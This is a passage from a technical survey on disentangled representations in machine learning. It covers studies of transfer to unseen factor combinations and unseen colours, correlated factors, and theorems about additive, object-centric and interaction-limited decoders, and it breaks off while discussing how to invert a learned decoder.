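In the tests with withheld combinations, the encoder had to handle images unlike any it had trained on. Many uses of a representation don't require this. An engineer might train an encoder once on a large unlabelled collection of images, then train a small predictor on its codes for each new task. The labelled examples for a task may cover only part of the collection, so a test image can be unlike any the predictor was trained on even though the encoder was trained on similar images.

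### New to the predictor or new to the encoder

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, tested the two situations separately. They used images of a robotic finger and a cube in a bowl-shaped stage, with seven factors: the angles of the finger's three joints, and the cube's rotation, colour and position along two axes. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations are impossible and the factors are correlated. They trained the encoders on a million simulated images, which cover about 0.065% of the possible combinations and include eight cube colours. They then trained predictors to recover the factors from the codes.

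| Predictor's training images | Test images | New to the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | The encoder's other seven colours | No |
| Four of the encoder's colours | The encoder's other four colours | No |
| All eight colours | Four further colours | Yes |
| All eight colours, simulated | Photographs of the real robot | Yes |

The researchers trained 1,080 β-VAEs, varying β, the size of the code, the random seed and whether they added noise to the input images. Half of the models learned from single images. The other half were weakly supervised, learning from pairs of images that differed in one unnamed factor. Only weak supervision produced fully disentangled codes, with 29% of the weakly supervised models reaching a disentanglement score D above 0.99.

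When the test images were new only to the predictor, models with higher disentanglement had lower errors on the factors other than colour. The correlation was strong for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and mild for neural networks, which benefited mainly from very high disentanglement. It was weaker when the colours were new to the encoder too, and minor at best on real photographs.

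The layout of the code can affect how well a predictor generalises. Suppose the code has two coordinates, position minus colour and position plus colour, and red has the value 0. On red cubes both coordinates equal the position, so training only on red cubes gives no basis for choosing between them. If a new cube's colour has the value 1, the first coordinate is 1 too low and the second is 1 too high. Their average would still equal the position, but the red cubes can't show that the average is a better predictor than either coordinate alone.

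If position and colour have separate coordinates, the colour coordinate is constant while the predictor trains on red cubes. A decision tree cannot split on a constant, so it ignores colour. A neural network may keep some of its initial weight on the colour coordinate, since a constant input does no harm during training. Its predictions may then change with the colour. This could be one reason trees benefited more. Another, given by Dittadi and colleagues, is that a neural network with enough data can learn to undo the mixing, while a tree splits on one coordinate at a time.

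All of this depends on the encoder getting the position coordinate right. Adding noise during training significantly improved predictions for images that were new to the encoder, but made no difference for familiar ones. The noise included smooth patches of light and dark that imitated real lighting. Models trained with it could locate the cube in real photographs to within 5% of the cube's range on each axis. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which introduced MPI3D, had found that learned models transferred poorly to real images, but settings chosen on simulated images were still useful for real ones.

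### Robots that learn by trial and error

Predicting factors is a simple task, so the same group went on to test robot control. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders and 11,520 control policies. The policies learned to reach the cube or push it to a target through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Each policy trained on four cube colours and received the encoder's code for the camera image, along with the joint angles and speeds.

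In the reaching task, disentanglement correlated weakly with success on colours that were new only to the policy, but not with success on colours that were also new to the encoder. A neural network also tended to predict the factors more accurately from the more disentangled codes. When Träuble and colleagues adjusted for this accuracy, the weak correlation disappeared.

They suspected that nothing encouraged the policies to exploit separate coordinates, so they repeated all the training with an L1 penalty on the first layer, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The penalty improved generalisation overall, but disentangled codes still had no clear advantage.

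The best guide to a policy's success was how well a simple factor predictor, using the same encoder, performed under the same kind of shift. Measuring this takes only a few labelled images. The researchers used this measure to pick 50 policies for the real robot, all trained only in simulation, and about 80% of them brought the finger to within 5 cm of a green or blue cube. Many policies could also reach a sphere, a shape that was not in the training data for the policies or their encoders. Some policies therefore generalised in this setting, but disentanglement did not explain which ones.

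### Why correlated factors become entangled

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) explains why correlations are a problem for methods that assume independent factors, using the example that taller people tend to have longer feet. A model with separate, independent coordinates for height and foot length would generate many short people with very long feet, who hardly ever occur in the data, and would therefore assign lower probability to real examples.

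Suppose the two factors are jointly Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are then independent. After rescaling, a code made of the sum and difference matches the usual prior of a VAE exactly. A code with one coordinate for each factor does not, and using it lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.51 nats per example. The two codes would fit equally well if the factors were independent, but the entangled code fits better when they are correlated. The paper proves more generally that a model with independent coordinates can match the distribution of correlated data exactly only if its code is entangled.

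To measure this effect in practice, the researchers trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which two factors tended to rise and fall together. The table shows how entangled the correlated pair was in the codes of models trained without supervision, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. The parameter σ is the spread around a perfect relationship, so a lower σ means a stronger correlation.

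| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robotic arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other data sets. Under strong correlation, the Shapes3D models typically had one coordinate that followed the line along which size and angle rose together and another that varied across that line, much like the sum and difference in the example. The usual disentanglement scores, which cover all the factors, were not enough to reveal the problem.

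A few labels can remove much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to identify the two entangled coordinates and fit a linear regression from them to the true factors, then replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels was barely better. The linear method can fail when the correlated factors are spread over more than two coordinates or when a factor has no natural order, but a small neural network can help in these cases.

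With weak supervision, the models trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor, as neighbouring video frames might, and needed no labels for the factors. They often reached perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data. Each pair shows that one factor can change while the other stays the same, which a single image cannot show.

### Unseen combinations with an entangled code

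Träuble and colleagues also gave a Shapes3D model images whose combinations of size and angle had almost zero probability in training. Of the 180 models trained at σ = 0.2, they chose the one with the highest DCI score, which still entangled size and angle. It reconstructed the new combinations correctly. In a plot of the two entangled coordinates, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the codes for the new images extended this grid beyond the training data.

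The highly disentangled models of Montero and colleagues, by contrast, could not reconstruct squares in the right half of the image. An entangled code can therefore generalise where a disentangled one fails, depending on the factors and the gap in the data. But the evidence is limited, because it is mainly a few reconstructions and plots from one model, with no average error reported for unseen combinations.

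### Independence given the factors

Ordinary supervised training does not separate correlated factors, even when they have labels. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) show why with a linear example in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*. Two factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training, and the model receives a noisy measurement of each. The table gives the share of the factors' variance that the predictions explain when the noise variance is a tenth as large.

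| Training goal | Correlation 0.8, as in training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the factors | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also make the two parts of the code independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also make them independent given either factor | 90.9% | 90.9% |

A model trained in the ordinary way predicts each factor as 0.81 times that factor's measurement plus 0.14 times the other factor's. The other measurement helps only because the factors are correlated, so it stops helping once the correlation is gone. If the correlation were reversed to −0.8, the share would fall to about 83%.

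Forcing the two parts of the code to be independent makes things worse, since accurate codes for correlated factors must be correlated. Funke and colleagues therefore require independence only once a factor is known. Among people of the same height, for example, the error in the code for height should be independent of the code for foot length. The model then has to predict each factor from its own measurement. This lowers performance by one percentage point in training but raises it by more than three when the correlation disappears.

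For images, the method gives each attribute its own part of the code. It takes images that share a value of one attribute, such as all the smiling faces, and swaps the other parts of their codes at random. A second network is trained to distinguish the swapped codes from the real ones, while the encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable.

Funke and colleagues tested the method on CelebA photographs, selected so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. The table shows error rates when the correlation in training was 0.8.

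| Group | Ordinary training | Independent codes | Independent given each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not smiling (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Men, smiling (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women, smiling (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Men, not smiling (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| Average of the four groups | 22.8% | 22.3% | 15.5% |

Ordinary training uses the correlation as a shortcut, so it fails on the rare groups. The conditional method roughly halves the error for men who are not smiling, but doubles it for both common groups. It is worth using if the correlation is likely to change or if mistakes on the rare groups matter most, but not if future images resemble the training set.

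In a smaller version with one coordinate per attribute, making the codes independent raised the disentanglement score D from 0.46 to 0.60, and the conditional method raised it to 0.81. Independent codes hardly improve the average error in the table, so a higher D does not guarantee a similar gain in accuracy.

The method requires the user to specify in advance which correlations to remove, and it works only for categorical attributes. It does not need every image to be fully labelled, and it also outperformed the alternatives with some of the labels removed.

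### Allowing every combination

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for labels by assuming only that every combination of factor values can occur, however rarely. This is weaker than assuming that the factors are independent. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are not independent, but a cow on sand is possible.

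During training, the method takes a batch of codes and looks at two coordinates at a time. It forms every combination of the values those coordinates take, finds the combination farthest from its nearest code in the batch, and adds that distance to the loss. If the batch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the combination (0, 1) is missing and is a distance of 1 from the nearest code. If all four corners are present, the penalty is zero, no matter how often each occurs.

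This can rule out some rotations. If two factors fill a square with sides of length 1, rotating the code by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. Pairing every value of one coordinate with every value of the other then fills a larger square around the diamond. The corners of this larger square are 0.5 away from the nearest code, so the rotated code gets a penalty and the original does not.

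The table shows median disentanglement scores D on uncorrelated test data for a β-VAE before and after adding the penalty.

| Correlations in training | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.32 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| One pair of factors | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.28 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.17 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 → 0.48 | Not possible | 0.12 → 0.14 |
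| One factor correlated with all others | 0.38 → 0.64 | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.16 |

The scores rise in every case but stay low on dSprites and MPI3D. On MPI3D, the best version used only the new penalty, with β set to zero.

Roth and colleagues also measured how well gradient-boosted trees could predict the factors on Shapes3D when the correlations differed between training and test data. The penalty made little difference for small shifts and more for large ones, with gains of up to 28%. It also helped more when labelled examples were few. They trained the trees on codes from the new distribution, so the test shows that the encoder's codes remained useful there, but not that a predictor trained on the old distribution would keep working.

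### When a predictor gains from separate factors

Separate coordinates help only some predictors. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) compares a disentangled code with an invertible linear mixture of it. The paper proves that a linear predictor trained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions from both codes, as long as the best weights are unique. The predictor can compensate for the mixing by changing its weights.

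The codes differ once the predictor must be sparse, meaning it may use only a few coordinates. If there are ten independent factors, each with variance 1, and the label equals one of them, a predictor using the disentangled code needs a single weight of 1. If the code is rotated so that the relevant factor is spread equally over all ten coordinates, the predictor needs ten weights, each with a magnitude of about 0.32.

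| Property of the predictor | Disentangled code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates needed for an exact prediction | 1 | 10 |
| Share of the variance explained by the best single coordinate | 100% | 10% |
| Sum of the squared weights (L2 penalty) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the absolute weights (L1 penalty) | 1 | 3.16 |

An L2 penalty treats the two codes alike, while an L1 penalty favours the disentangled one. Separate coordinates can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. Without noise, ordinary linear regression generally needs ten examples to determine ten weights. If we know that only one weight is nonzero, two are normally enough to identify it and find its value.

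In a simulation, Lachapelle and colleagues compared L1 and L2 penalties on disentangled and entangled codes. The disentangled code with an L1 penalty performed clearly best when the label depended on only 5% of the factors and there were very few examples. With more examples, all combinations performed about equally well. This may explain why the L1 penalty gave disentangled codes no advantage in robot control, since those policies trained for at least 400,000 steps and needed several factors at once.

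Sparse tasks can also help a model learn a disentangled code. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that the code must be disentangled if the model learns many tasks that each depend on a few factors, and its predictors are constrained to be as sparse as the tasks allow. The tasks must also be varied enough. For example, the tasks that don't use a given factor must together use all the others. The factors themselves may be correlated, and in experiments on Shapes3D the method coped well with strong correlations. On miniImageNet, a benchmark for learning new classes of photographs from a few examples, sparse predictors were about as accurate as ordinary ones while using fewer features.

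### Abstract reasoning and symbolic codes

Disentanglement also helped models learn to solve visual puzzles from few examples. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) generated puzzles from modified dSprites and Shapes3D images. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last image missing and six possible answers. One to three factors stay constant within each row, so the correct answer might be the only option with the same object colour and size as the other two images in its row.

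The researchers trained 360 encoders without supervision, using four families of methods, and then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the encoders' codes. Networks with more disentangled codes needed fewer puzzles to reach a given accuracy. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable gain of this kind when the task was to predict single factors. The results may differ because a puzzle requires comparing the same factor across several images, which is simple if the factor has its own coordinate. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzles on Shapes3D and found a benefit only with few training examples. The training and test puzzles came from the same generator, so these results show how quickly the networks learned rather than how well they performed under distribution shift.

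*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) tests learning from very few combinations. In a winner-take-all bottleneck, only the most active unit in each group passes on its signal, which turns the code into discrete symbols. Classifiers trained on this code with 100 of the 5,400 combinations had an average AUC of 0.993 on withheld ones. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect. The researchers chose the combinations at random, which usually makes the test easier than withholding a whole region, as Montero and colleagues did. Still, the result shows that a simple classifier can generalise to nearly all the missing combinations if its code is suitable.

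### Correlation and cause

Most of the evidence in favour of disentanglement comes from training many encoders and checking whether those with higher disentanglement scores also transfer better. But the encoders also differ in other ways, such as how they were trained. If encoders trained without supervision had scores around 0.3 and errors around 0.10, and those trained with weak supervision had scores around 0.9 and errors around 0.05, the overall correlation would be strong even if disentanglement made no difference within either group. Dittadi and colleagues' models include both kinds of training, and the more disentangled codes also made the factors easier to predict on familiar images.

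Träuble and colleagues' adjustment for prediction accuracy in the robot study addresses this problem but could hide a real benefit of disentanglement. Separate coordinates may improve transfer by making factors easier to predict, and comparing only encoders with equal accuracy would miss that improvement. The correlation vanished after the adjustment, so disentanglement added nothing detectable beyond accuracy, but it may have contributed to the accuracy itself.

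A cleaner experiment would compare a trained encoder's code with a rotated copy of that code. Both versions contain the same information and the same encoder errors on unfamiliar images, so any difference in transfer must come from how the predictor uses the coordinates. Lachapelle and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a simulation, and disentanglement gave a significant advantage only when the task was sparse, the predictor had a sparsity penalty and labelled examples were scarce.

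## Proofs about when a decoder extends to unseen combinations

In the controlled tests, even generators given the exact factors drew many unseen combinations incorrectly. Kilbertus and colleagues had assumed that a model fitted to a causal mechanism approximately identifies it. Since 2023, researchers have replaced this assumption with proofs for restricted kinds of generator, all of which limit how the parts of an image may affect one another.

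### Why the generator needs a restriction

Suppose the factors a and b can each be 0 or 1, and f(a, b) is the brightness of one pixel. The training images show three of the four combinations:

f(0, 0) = 10, f(1, 0) = 14, f(0, 1) = 13

Generators that give 17, 0 or 200 for f(1, 1) all fit these images perfectly. More images of the same three combinations would not help choose between them. A better code would not help either, because each generator already receives a and b as separate inputs.

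If the generator has to be additive, this freedom disappears. With f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), the terms g(0) and h(0) cancel in the following sum:

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 14 + 13 − 10 = 17

Now suppose that the pixel really follows

f(a, b) = 10 + 4a + 3b + 2ab

The product ab is zero in all three training combinations, so the training images are the same as before. The additive prediction for f(1, 1) is still 17, but the correct value is now 19.

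When additivity does hold, a few training combinations can determine the decoder's output for all the others. If factors a and b each have ten values, 19 well-chosen combinations out of the 100 are enough. Each one links a value of a to a value of b, and connecting all 20 values takes 19 links. The remaining outputs can then be found by adding and subtracting the known ones. The diffusion models of Jeong and colleagues still made errors after training on 50 of 100 combinations, but they were not restricted to additive functions.

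The table compares four theoretical results. Each guarantees that the decoder is correct on every combination of part values, provided that each value occurred separately in training. A part is a group of one or more factors, such as all the properties of one object.

| Result | Restriction on the true generator | Does training supply the factors? | What training recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive decoders | The image is a sum of one image per part | No | The parts, up to their order and an invertible change within each |
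| Known composition function | A known rule combines one image per part | Yes | The function that draws each part |
| Object-centric decoders | Each pixel responds to at most one object at a time | No | The objects, up to the same changes |
| Interaction asymmetry | Different parts interact less than the pieces of a single part do | No | The parts, up to the same changes |

### Finding the parts with an additive decoder

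In the example, the generator received a and b, but an autoencoder has to find them. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled images do not determine the factors without further assumptions. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) shows that additivity can be such an assumption.

Suppose the images show two balls that move in two dimensions. An additive decoder draws each ball from its own pair of coordinates and adds the two pictures. If the true generator is also additive and the autoencoder reconstructs every training image perfectly, then under some further conditions each learned pair of coordinates describes exactly one ball. The pairs may be in either order, and each may describe its ball's position along rotated or curved axes.

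The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two single factors, a and b. Let s and t be the learned coordinates, so that a and b are functions of s and t. The learned decoder is additive in s and t, which means that its mixed derivative with respect to them is zero. Applying the chain rule to g(a) + h(b) gives

0 = g″ · aₛaₜ + g′ · aₛₜ + h″ · bₛbₜ + h′ · bₛₜ

Subscripts mark partial derivatives, so aₛ is the rate at which a changes with s. Each of g′, g″, h′ and h″ is a list with one number per pixel. If the four lists are linearly independent, their weighted sum is zero in every pixel only if all four multipliers are zero. In particular, aₛaₜ = 0, so a cannot change with both s and t at the same point.

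Lachapelle and colleagues call this independence sufficient nonlinearity. A linear generator fails the condition because g″ and h″ are zero, so any mixture of its factors fits equally well.

Some nonlinear generators fail too. Liang and colleagues' white spot at position (x, y) is a Gaussian, so the logarithm of its brightness at pixel (p, q) is proportional to

−(p − x)² − (q − y)²

This is additive in x and y, but it is also additive in the two coordinates obtained by rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so fitting an additive decoder cannot determine which pair the program used. We can take logarithms here because the theorem also covers images that become additive after a known, invertible change to the pixel values.

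The theorem does not require the factors to be independent, but it has several other conditions:

- The factors vary continuously, and the code has the right number of coordinates.
- Each image determines its factors. Two identical balls violate this, because swapping them leaves the image unchanged.
- The training combinations form one connected region. Otherwise a coordinate could describe one ball in one region and the other ball in another.
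- Different values of a part always produce different pictures of that part.

Under these conditions, the learned function for each part equals the true one, except for a constant image that may be added to one part and subtracted from another. The constants cancel in the sum, so the decoder is also correct on new combinations.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with two balls that moved only up and down and were never both in the upper half of a training image. The additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half, while an ordinary decoder could not, although both decoders had reconstructed the training images well. They also scored how well each model's code matched the balls' true heights, with 100 as a perfect score. The additive model scored 91.5 on familiar combinations and 89.5 on new ones, compared with 70.6 and 73.7 for the ordinary one.

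A new combination may be physically impossible. If the training images include one ball at position 1 and the other at position 2, and also the reverse, the guarantee seems to extend to both balls at position 1. Two balls cannot occupy the same place, so the decoder has no correct image to match.

### Objects that affect separate pixels

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) makes a stricter assumption about images. Each pixel may depend on only one object at a time, though which object that is can change as the objects move. The pixels of a single object must also share information. Without this second condition, two dots that move independently could count as one object or as two.

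In their proof, recovering the objects from the training images requires the decoder to obey the one-object-per-pixel rule only on the training codes. Drawing new combinations also requires the decoder to be additive everywhere. The proof covers the encoder only if the encoder receives additional training on new combinations.

Many object-centric models break additivity because their decoders use the softmax function to combine objects. The decoder gives each object a score at every pixel, and the softmax converts these scores into shares that sum to 1. If object A scores 2 at some pixel and object B scores 0, A's share is 0.88. If B moves and its score rises to 2, A's share falls to 0.50, even though A has not changed.

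Wiedemer and colleagues found that such a decoder in Slot Attention, a widely used model, drew new combinations of two objects badly. They replaced the softmax with a function that calculates each object's share from that object's score alone. This made the decoder additive, and it then handled the new combinations.

### Occlusion under a known rule

Some decoders use softmax shares because additive decoders cannot represent one object hiding another. If a square of brightness 0.9 moves in front of a circle of brightness 0.4, the overlapping pixels should be 0.9, but adding the two pictures gives 1.3. The circle's factors have not changed, so its part of the decoder cannot make those pixels disappear.

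Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow occlusion by assuming that the rule for combining the parts is already known:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each function φ draws one part, and C combines the drawings, for example by putting one in front of another. The model only has to learn the φ functions. It receives the true factors of every training image, so the result does not show how an autoencoder would find those factors.

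The training data must contain every value of each part and show enough of it. If a square always covers the left edge of a circle in training, no image shows that edge, and the model could draw anything there. The theorem therefore requires images in which the circle stays the same and the square moves, so that every pixel of the circle is visible in at least one of them. Its other conditions are technical, such as smoothness and one training combination on which the learned and true φ functions agree.

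The models learned to draw two shapes from their positions, sizes, colours and types. The table gives R² over all combinations, most of which were not in the training data. The composed model has a separate network for each shape and a fixed rule that lets one cover the other. The ordinary network has about the same number of parameters.

| Model | Training combinations | R² on all combinations |
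|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | One shape keeps its base settings while the other varies, with two base settings for the front shape | −0.50 |
| Composed model | The same | 0.95 |
| Composed model | The two shapes are always fairly similar | 0.95 |
| Composed model | As in the first two rows, but some positions never occur | 0.90 |
| Composed model | The two shapes are so similar that one always hides part of the other | 0.59 |

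Both models fitted the training combinations well, with an R² of about 0.95. On the full set, the ordinary network did worse than always predicting the average image. Both models received the exact factors, so the composed model succeeded because of the rule the researchers built into it.

### Allowing parts to interact

The rule for combining parts is often unknown, and objects can interact in ways other than hiding each other, as when a shiny cube reflects the cylinder next to it. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) allows some interaction between parts, as long as the pieces within each part interact in more complex ways. For example, a car can move without changing the street, but its front half can't move without its back half.

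They measure the complexity of an interaction with derivatives. For two single factors, the definitions amount to the following.

| Order of interaction | Meaning | Form of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No pixel responds to both factors at once | At any point, each pixel depends on a or b, but not both |
| 1 | The effect of a on a pixel does not depend on b | g(a) + h(b) |
| 2 | The effect of a may change with b, but only at a constant rate | g(a) + h(b) + c · ab |

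The earlier formula with the term 2ab has an interaction of order 2. Training images from only three corners could not reveal this term, but a wider range of images can. Suppose a and b vary continuously from 0 to 1, and training leaves out only the cases in which both exceed 0.5. The training images then include

f(0.5, 0.5) − f(0.5, 0) − f(0, 0.5) + f(0, 0) = 14 − 12 − 11.5 + 10 = 0.5

At that point ab is 0.25, so c must be 2. Adding c to the additive prediction for f(1, 1) gives the correct value, 19. The general proof uses the same idea. If the interaction is a polynomial of limited degree, its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

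Brady and colleagues prove two theorems for interactions of order 0, 1 and 2. The disentanglement theorem covers the training combinations. It requires that different parts interact at most at the chosen order, and that no part can be split into two pieces that also interact only that weakly. Otherwise, the model might put the two pieces in different places without losing accuracy. The theorem also requires conditions on the shape of the training region and a version of sufficient nonlinearity. By the generalisation theorem, a decoder that has separated the parts on the training data is also correct on new combinations if both it and the true generator respect the limit on interactions everywhere.

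The conditions for object-centric decoders and additive decoders correspond to orders 0 and 1. Brady and colleagues expect the theorems to hold for higher orders but have not proved it.

Their experiments tested how well a model separates objects, but did not test whether it can draw new combinations. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with shadows and reflections, they compared a decoder that draws objects almost independently with a Transformer penalised for unnecessary interactions. The two assigned pixels to objects about equally well (97.0 and 96.5 out of 100), but only the Transformer reproduced the reflections.

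### Separating the factors is not enough

A model can recover the factors perfectly on its training data and still fail on new combinations. The simplest example is the generator that gives 200 for f(1, 1), which uses the true factors as its code and is correct on every training image. Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that disentanglement leads to correct new images only if something also restricts the decoder.

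Checking the restriction on the training data is not enough either. Brady and colleagues give an example in which the training combinations form a horseshoe:

- The spine covers a from −1 to 0 and b from −2 to 2.
- The upper arm covers a from 0 to 1 and b from 1 to 2.
- The lower arm covers a from 0 to 1 and b from −2 to −1.

The pixel equals a³ in the upper arm and 0 everywhere else. Near every training point, the effect of a does not depend on b, so the generator is locally additive. But raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the pixel in the upper arm and nothing in the lower one. At a = 1 and b = 0, between the arms, the additive formula therefore gives 1 or 0, depending on which arm the data come from.

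This is difficult in practice because a penalty during training acts only on the codes that occur in training. Building the formula with product terms into the decoder would instead make the limit hold everywhere. But Brady and colleagues found such decoders hard to train even on toy data. They also expect the formula to be too restrictive for realistic images, and they leave the problem open.

### New combinations, but not new values

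None of these results covers values outside the training range. An additive generator can draw a = 2 only if it has learned g(2), and training images in which a never exceeds 1 do not determine g(2). The doubling mechanism had the same problem. Gaps inside the range also cause it. In the experiment with missing positions, the composed model's errors were concentrated at those positions. A decoder may still fill a gap for other reasons. For example, a network that draws a shape the same way at every position does not need training images of it at every position.

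The guarantee also depends on what counts as a part. Montero and colleagues withheld squares from the right half of the image. If shape and position are separate parts, a square on the right is a new combination of familiar values, but the additive theorem does not apply because the picture is not a sum of a shape image and a position image. If the whole object is a single part, the generator satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem still gives no guarantee because a square on the right is a value of that part that never occurred in training.

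Allowing limited interactions does not solve this. The brightness of a blurred spot at a given pixel depends on the spot's position and size through a Gaussian curve, which has interactions of every order. Brady and colleagues also point out that a single property such as horizontal position may have a fairly simple effect on the image, so this effect may be no more complex than the property's interactions with other properties. The proofs are therefore better suited to scenes with several objects than to the shape, size and position of one object, which were the hard cases in the controlled tests.

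### Light and shadow

Lighting can break the assumptions even when objects do not overlap. The brightness of a matt surface is the light that reaches it multiplied by the share it reflects. The theorems for order 2 would allow this product if the two numbers were the factors, but a factor is more likely to be the position of an object that casts a shadow. As the shadow's edge passes over a pixel, the light there decreases nonlinearly, so the effect of the surface's colour also changes nonlinearly with the object's position. The proofs do not cover interactions of this higher order.

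Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, as it did for the white spot. This fails if the surface is glossy, because a highlight adds light that does not depend on the surface's colour in the same way, so the logarithm of the total is not a sum of separate terms.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a decoder may still work on real scenes despite these failures. In the experiment with two shapes, Wiedemer and colleagues also tried a rule with adjustable transparency, for which no training set can meet their visibility condition. The model still reached an R² of 0.98 on all combinations, higher than any model that met the condition.

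Brady and colleagues (2025) compared a decoder that has built-in limits on interactions to a more flexible Transformer decoder. On unseen combinations, classifiers based on the limited decoder reached 83.4% accuracy, and those based on the Transformer decoder reached 78.5%. The researchers suggest that the way networks learn may favour suitable decoders even without an explicit restriction.

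## Training an encoder compared with inverting a learned decoder

The proofs about unseen combinations give conditions under which a network that has learned to draw penguins and deserts will also draw a penguin in a desert. Recognising that penguin requires the opposite mapping, from image to code. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady and colleagues compare training an encoder and relying on it for every image with learning a decoder and inverting it. They argue that inversion makes new combinations much easier to handle, and offer their theory as a formal justification of the conjecture Kilbertus and colleagues made in 2018.

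### Why an encoder is harder to constrain

The theory assumes that the parts of an image interact only to a limited degree, as in the work on interaction asymmetry. In the simplest case the generator is additive and each part is a single factor. A decoder f with factors a and b then has to satisfy

∂²f/∂a∂b = 0

at every code. This equation is the same whatever the images look like. Researchers can build it into the decoder with an additive design, or they can penalise violations during training. Calculating the penalty takes only a code, so they could even apply it to combinations for which they have no images.

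No equally simple rule works for encoders. Suppose an image has two pixels:

x₁ = a − b²

x₂ = b + b² − a

No term contains both factors, so this generator is additive. Its inverse is

b = x₁ + x₂

a = x₁ + (x₁ + x₂)²

The formula for a includes the product 2x₁x₂, so a rule against multiplying pixels would exclude the correct encoder. When there are as many pixels as factors, we can still constrain the encoder by requiring its second derivatives to form a diagonal matrix once we convert them from pixel coordinates to factor coordinates.

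Real images have far more pixels than factors, which removes even this rule. Add a third pixel, x₃ = a. An encoder can now read a directly from x₃, or it can use

x₃ + λ(x₁ + (x₁ + x₂)² − x₃)

with any λ, because the bracket is zero for every image that the generator can produce. At λ = 0 the encoder is a straight line, and at λ = 1,000 it is strongly curved, yet both are correct on every possible image.

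Theorem 3.2 of the paper generalises this. Let d_z be the number of factors and d_x the number of pixel values, with d_x ≥ d_z³. Take any image x₀, any symmetric matrices B₁, …, B_{d_z} and almost any matrix A of the right sizes. Then the assumed class contains a generator f, with an encoder g that inverts it, such that

f(0) = x₀, Dg(x₀) = A and D²g_l(x₀) = B_l for every l from 1 to d_z

Here Dg contains the encoder's first derivatives, and D²g_l contains the second derivatives of its l-th output. For a correct encoder, these derivatives can take almost any values at any one image, so a rule about them cannot exclude the wrong encoders. The images in the experiments have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the theorem covers up to 53 factors. Brady and colleagues expect a weaker condition, d_x ≥ d_z(d_z + 1)/2, to be enough in general, which would allow up to 548 factors.

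Some structure survives, but only along the directions in which possible images vary. A researcher could estimate these directions around a picture of a penguin in snow by using similar training images. There are no such training images around a picture of a penguin in a desert, so the rule depends on images that are missing from the training set.

Choosing a suitable architecture may not help either. The paper shows that, when there are as many pixels as factors, a class of encoders can approximate every continuous function if it contains the inverse of every additive generator and the sum of any two of its members. Restricting an encoder to such a class therefore excludes almost nothing. Linear models on fixed features and infinitely wide networks meet the condition on sums, but networks of a fixed size generally do not, so a practical architecture with the right bias could still exist.

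Theorem 3.2 also does not account for the information in the training images. It shows that some generator fits each choice of derivatives, but a learner has thousands of images that only some generators could have produced. Within the assumed class, those images even determine what the unseen combinations look like, so the training data contain the information that a correct encoder needs. Learning a decoder is a way to extract it. The theorem also does not imply that ordinary encoders must fail, since training may happen to find one that generalises.

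### Search and replay

An autoencoder's encoder already inverts the decoder on images like those in training. For new combinations, Brady and colleagues use two further methods.

Gradient-based search looks for the code whose picture is closest to the image x:

z* = argmin_z ‖x − f(z)‖²

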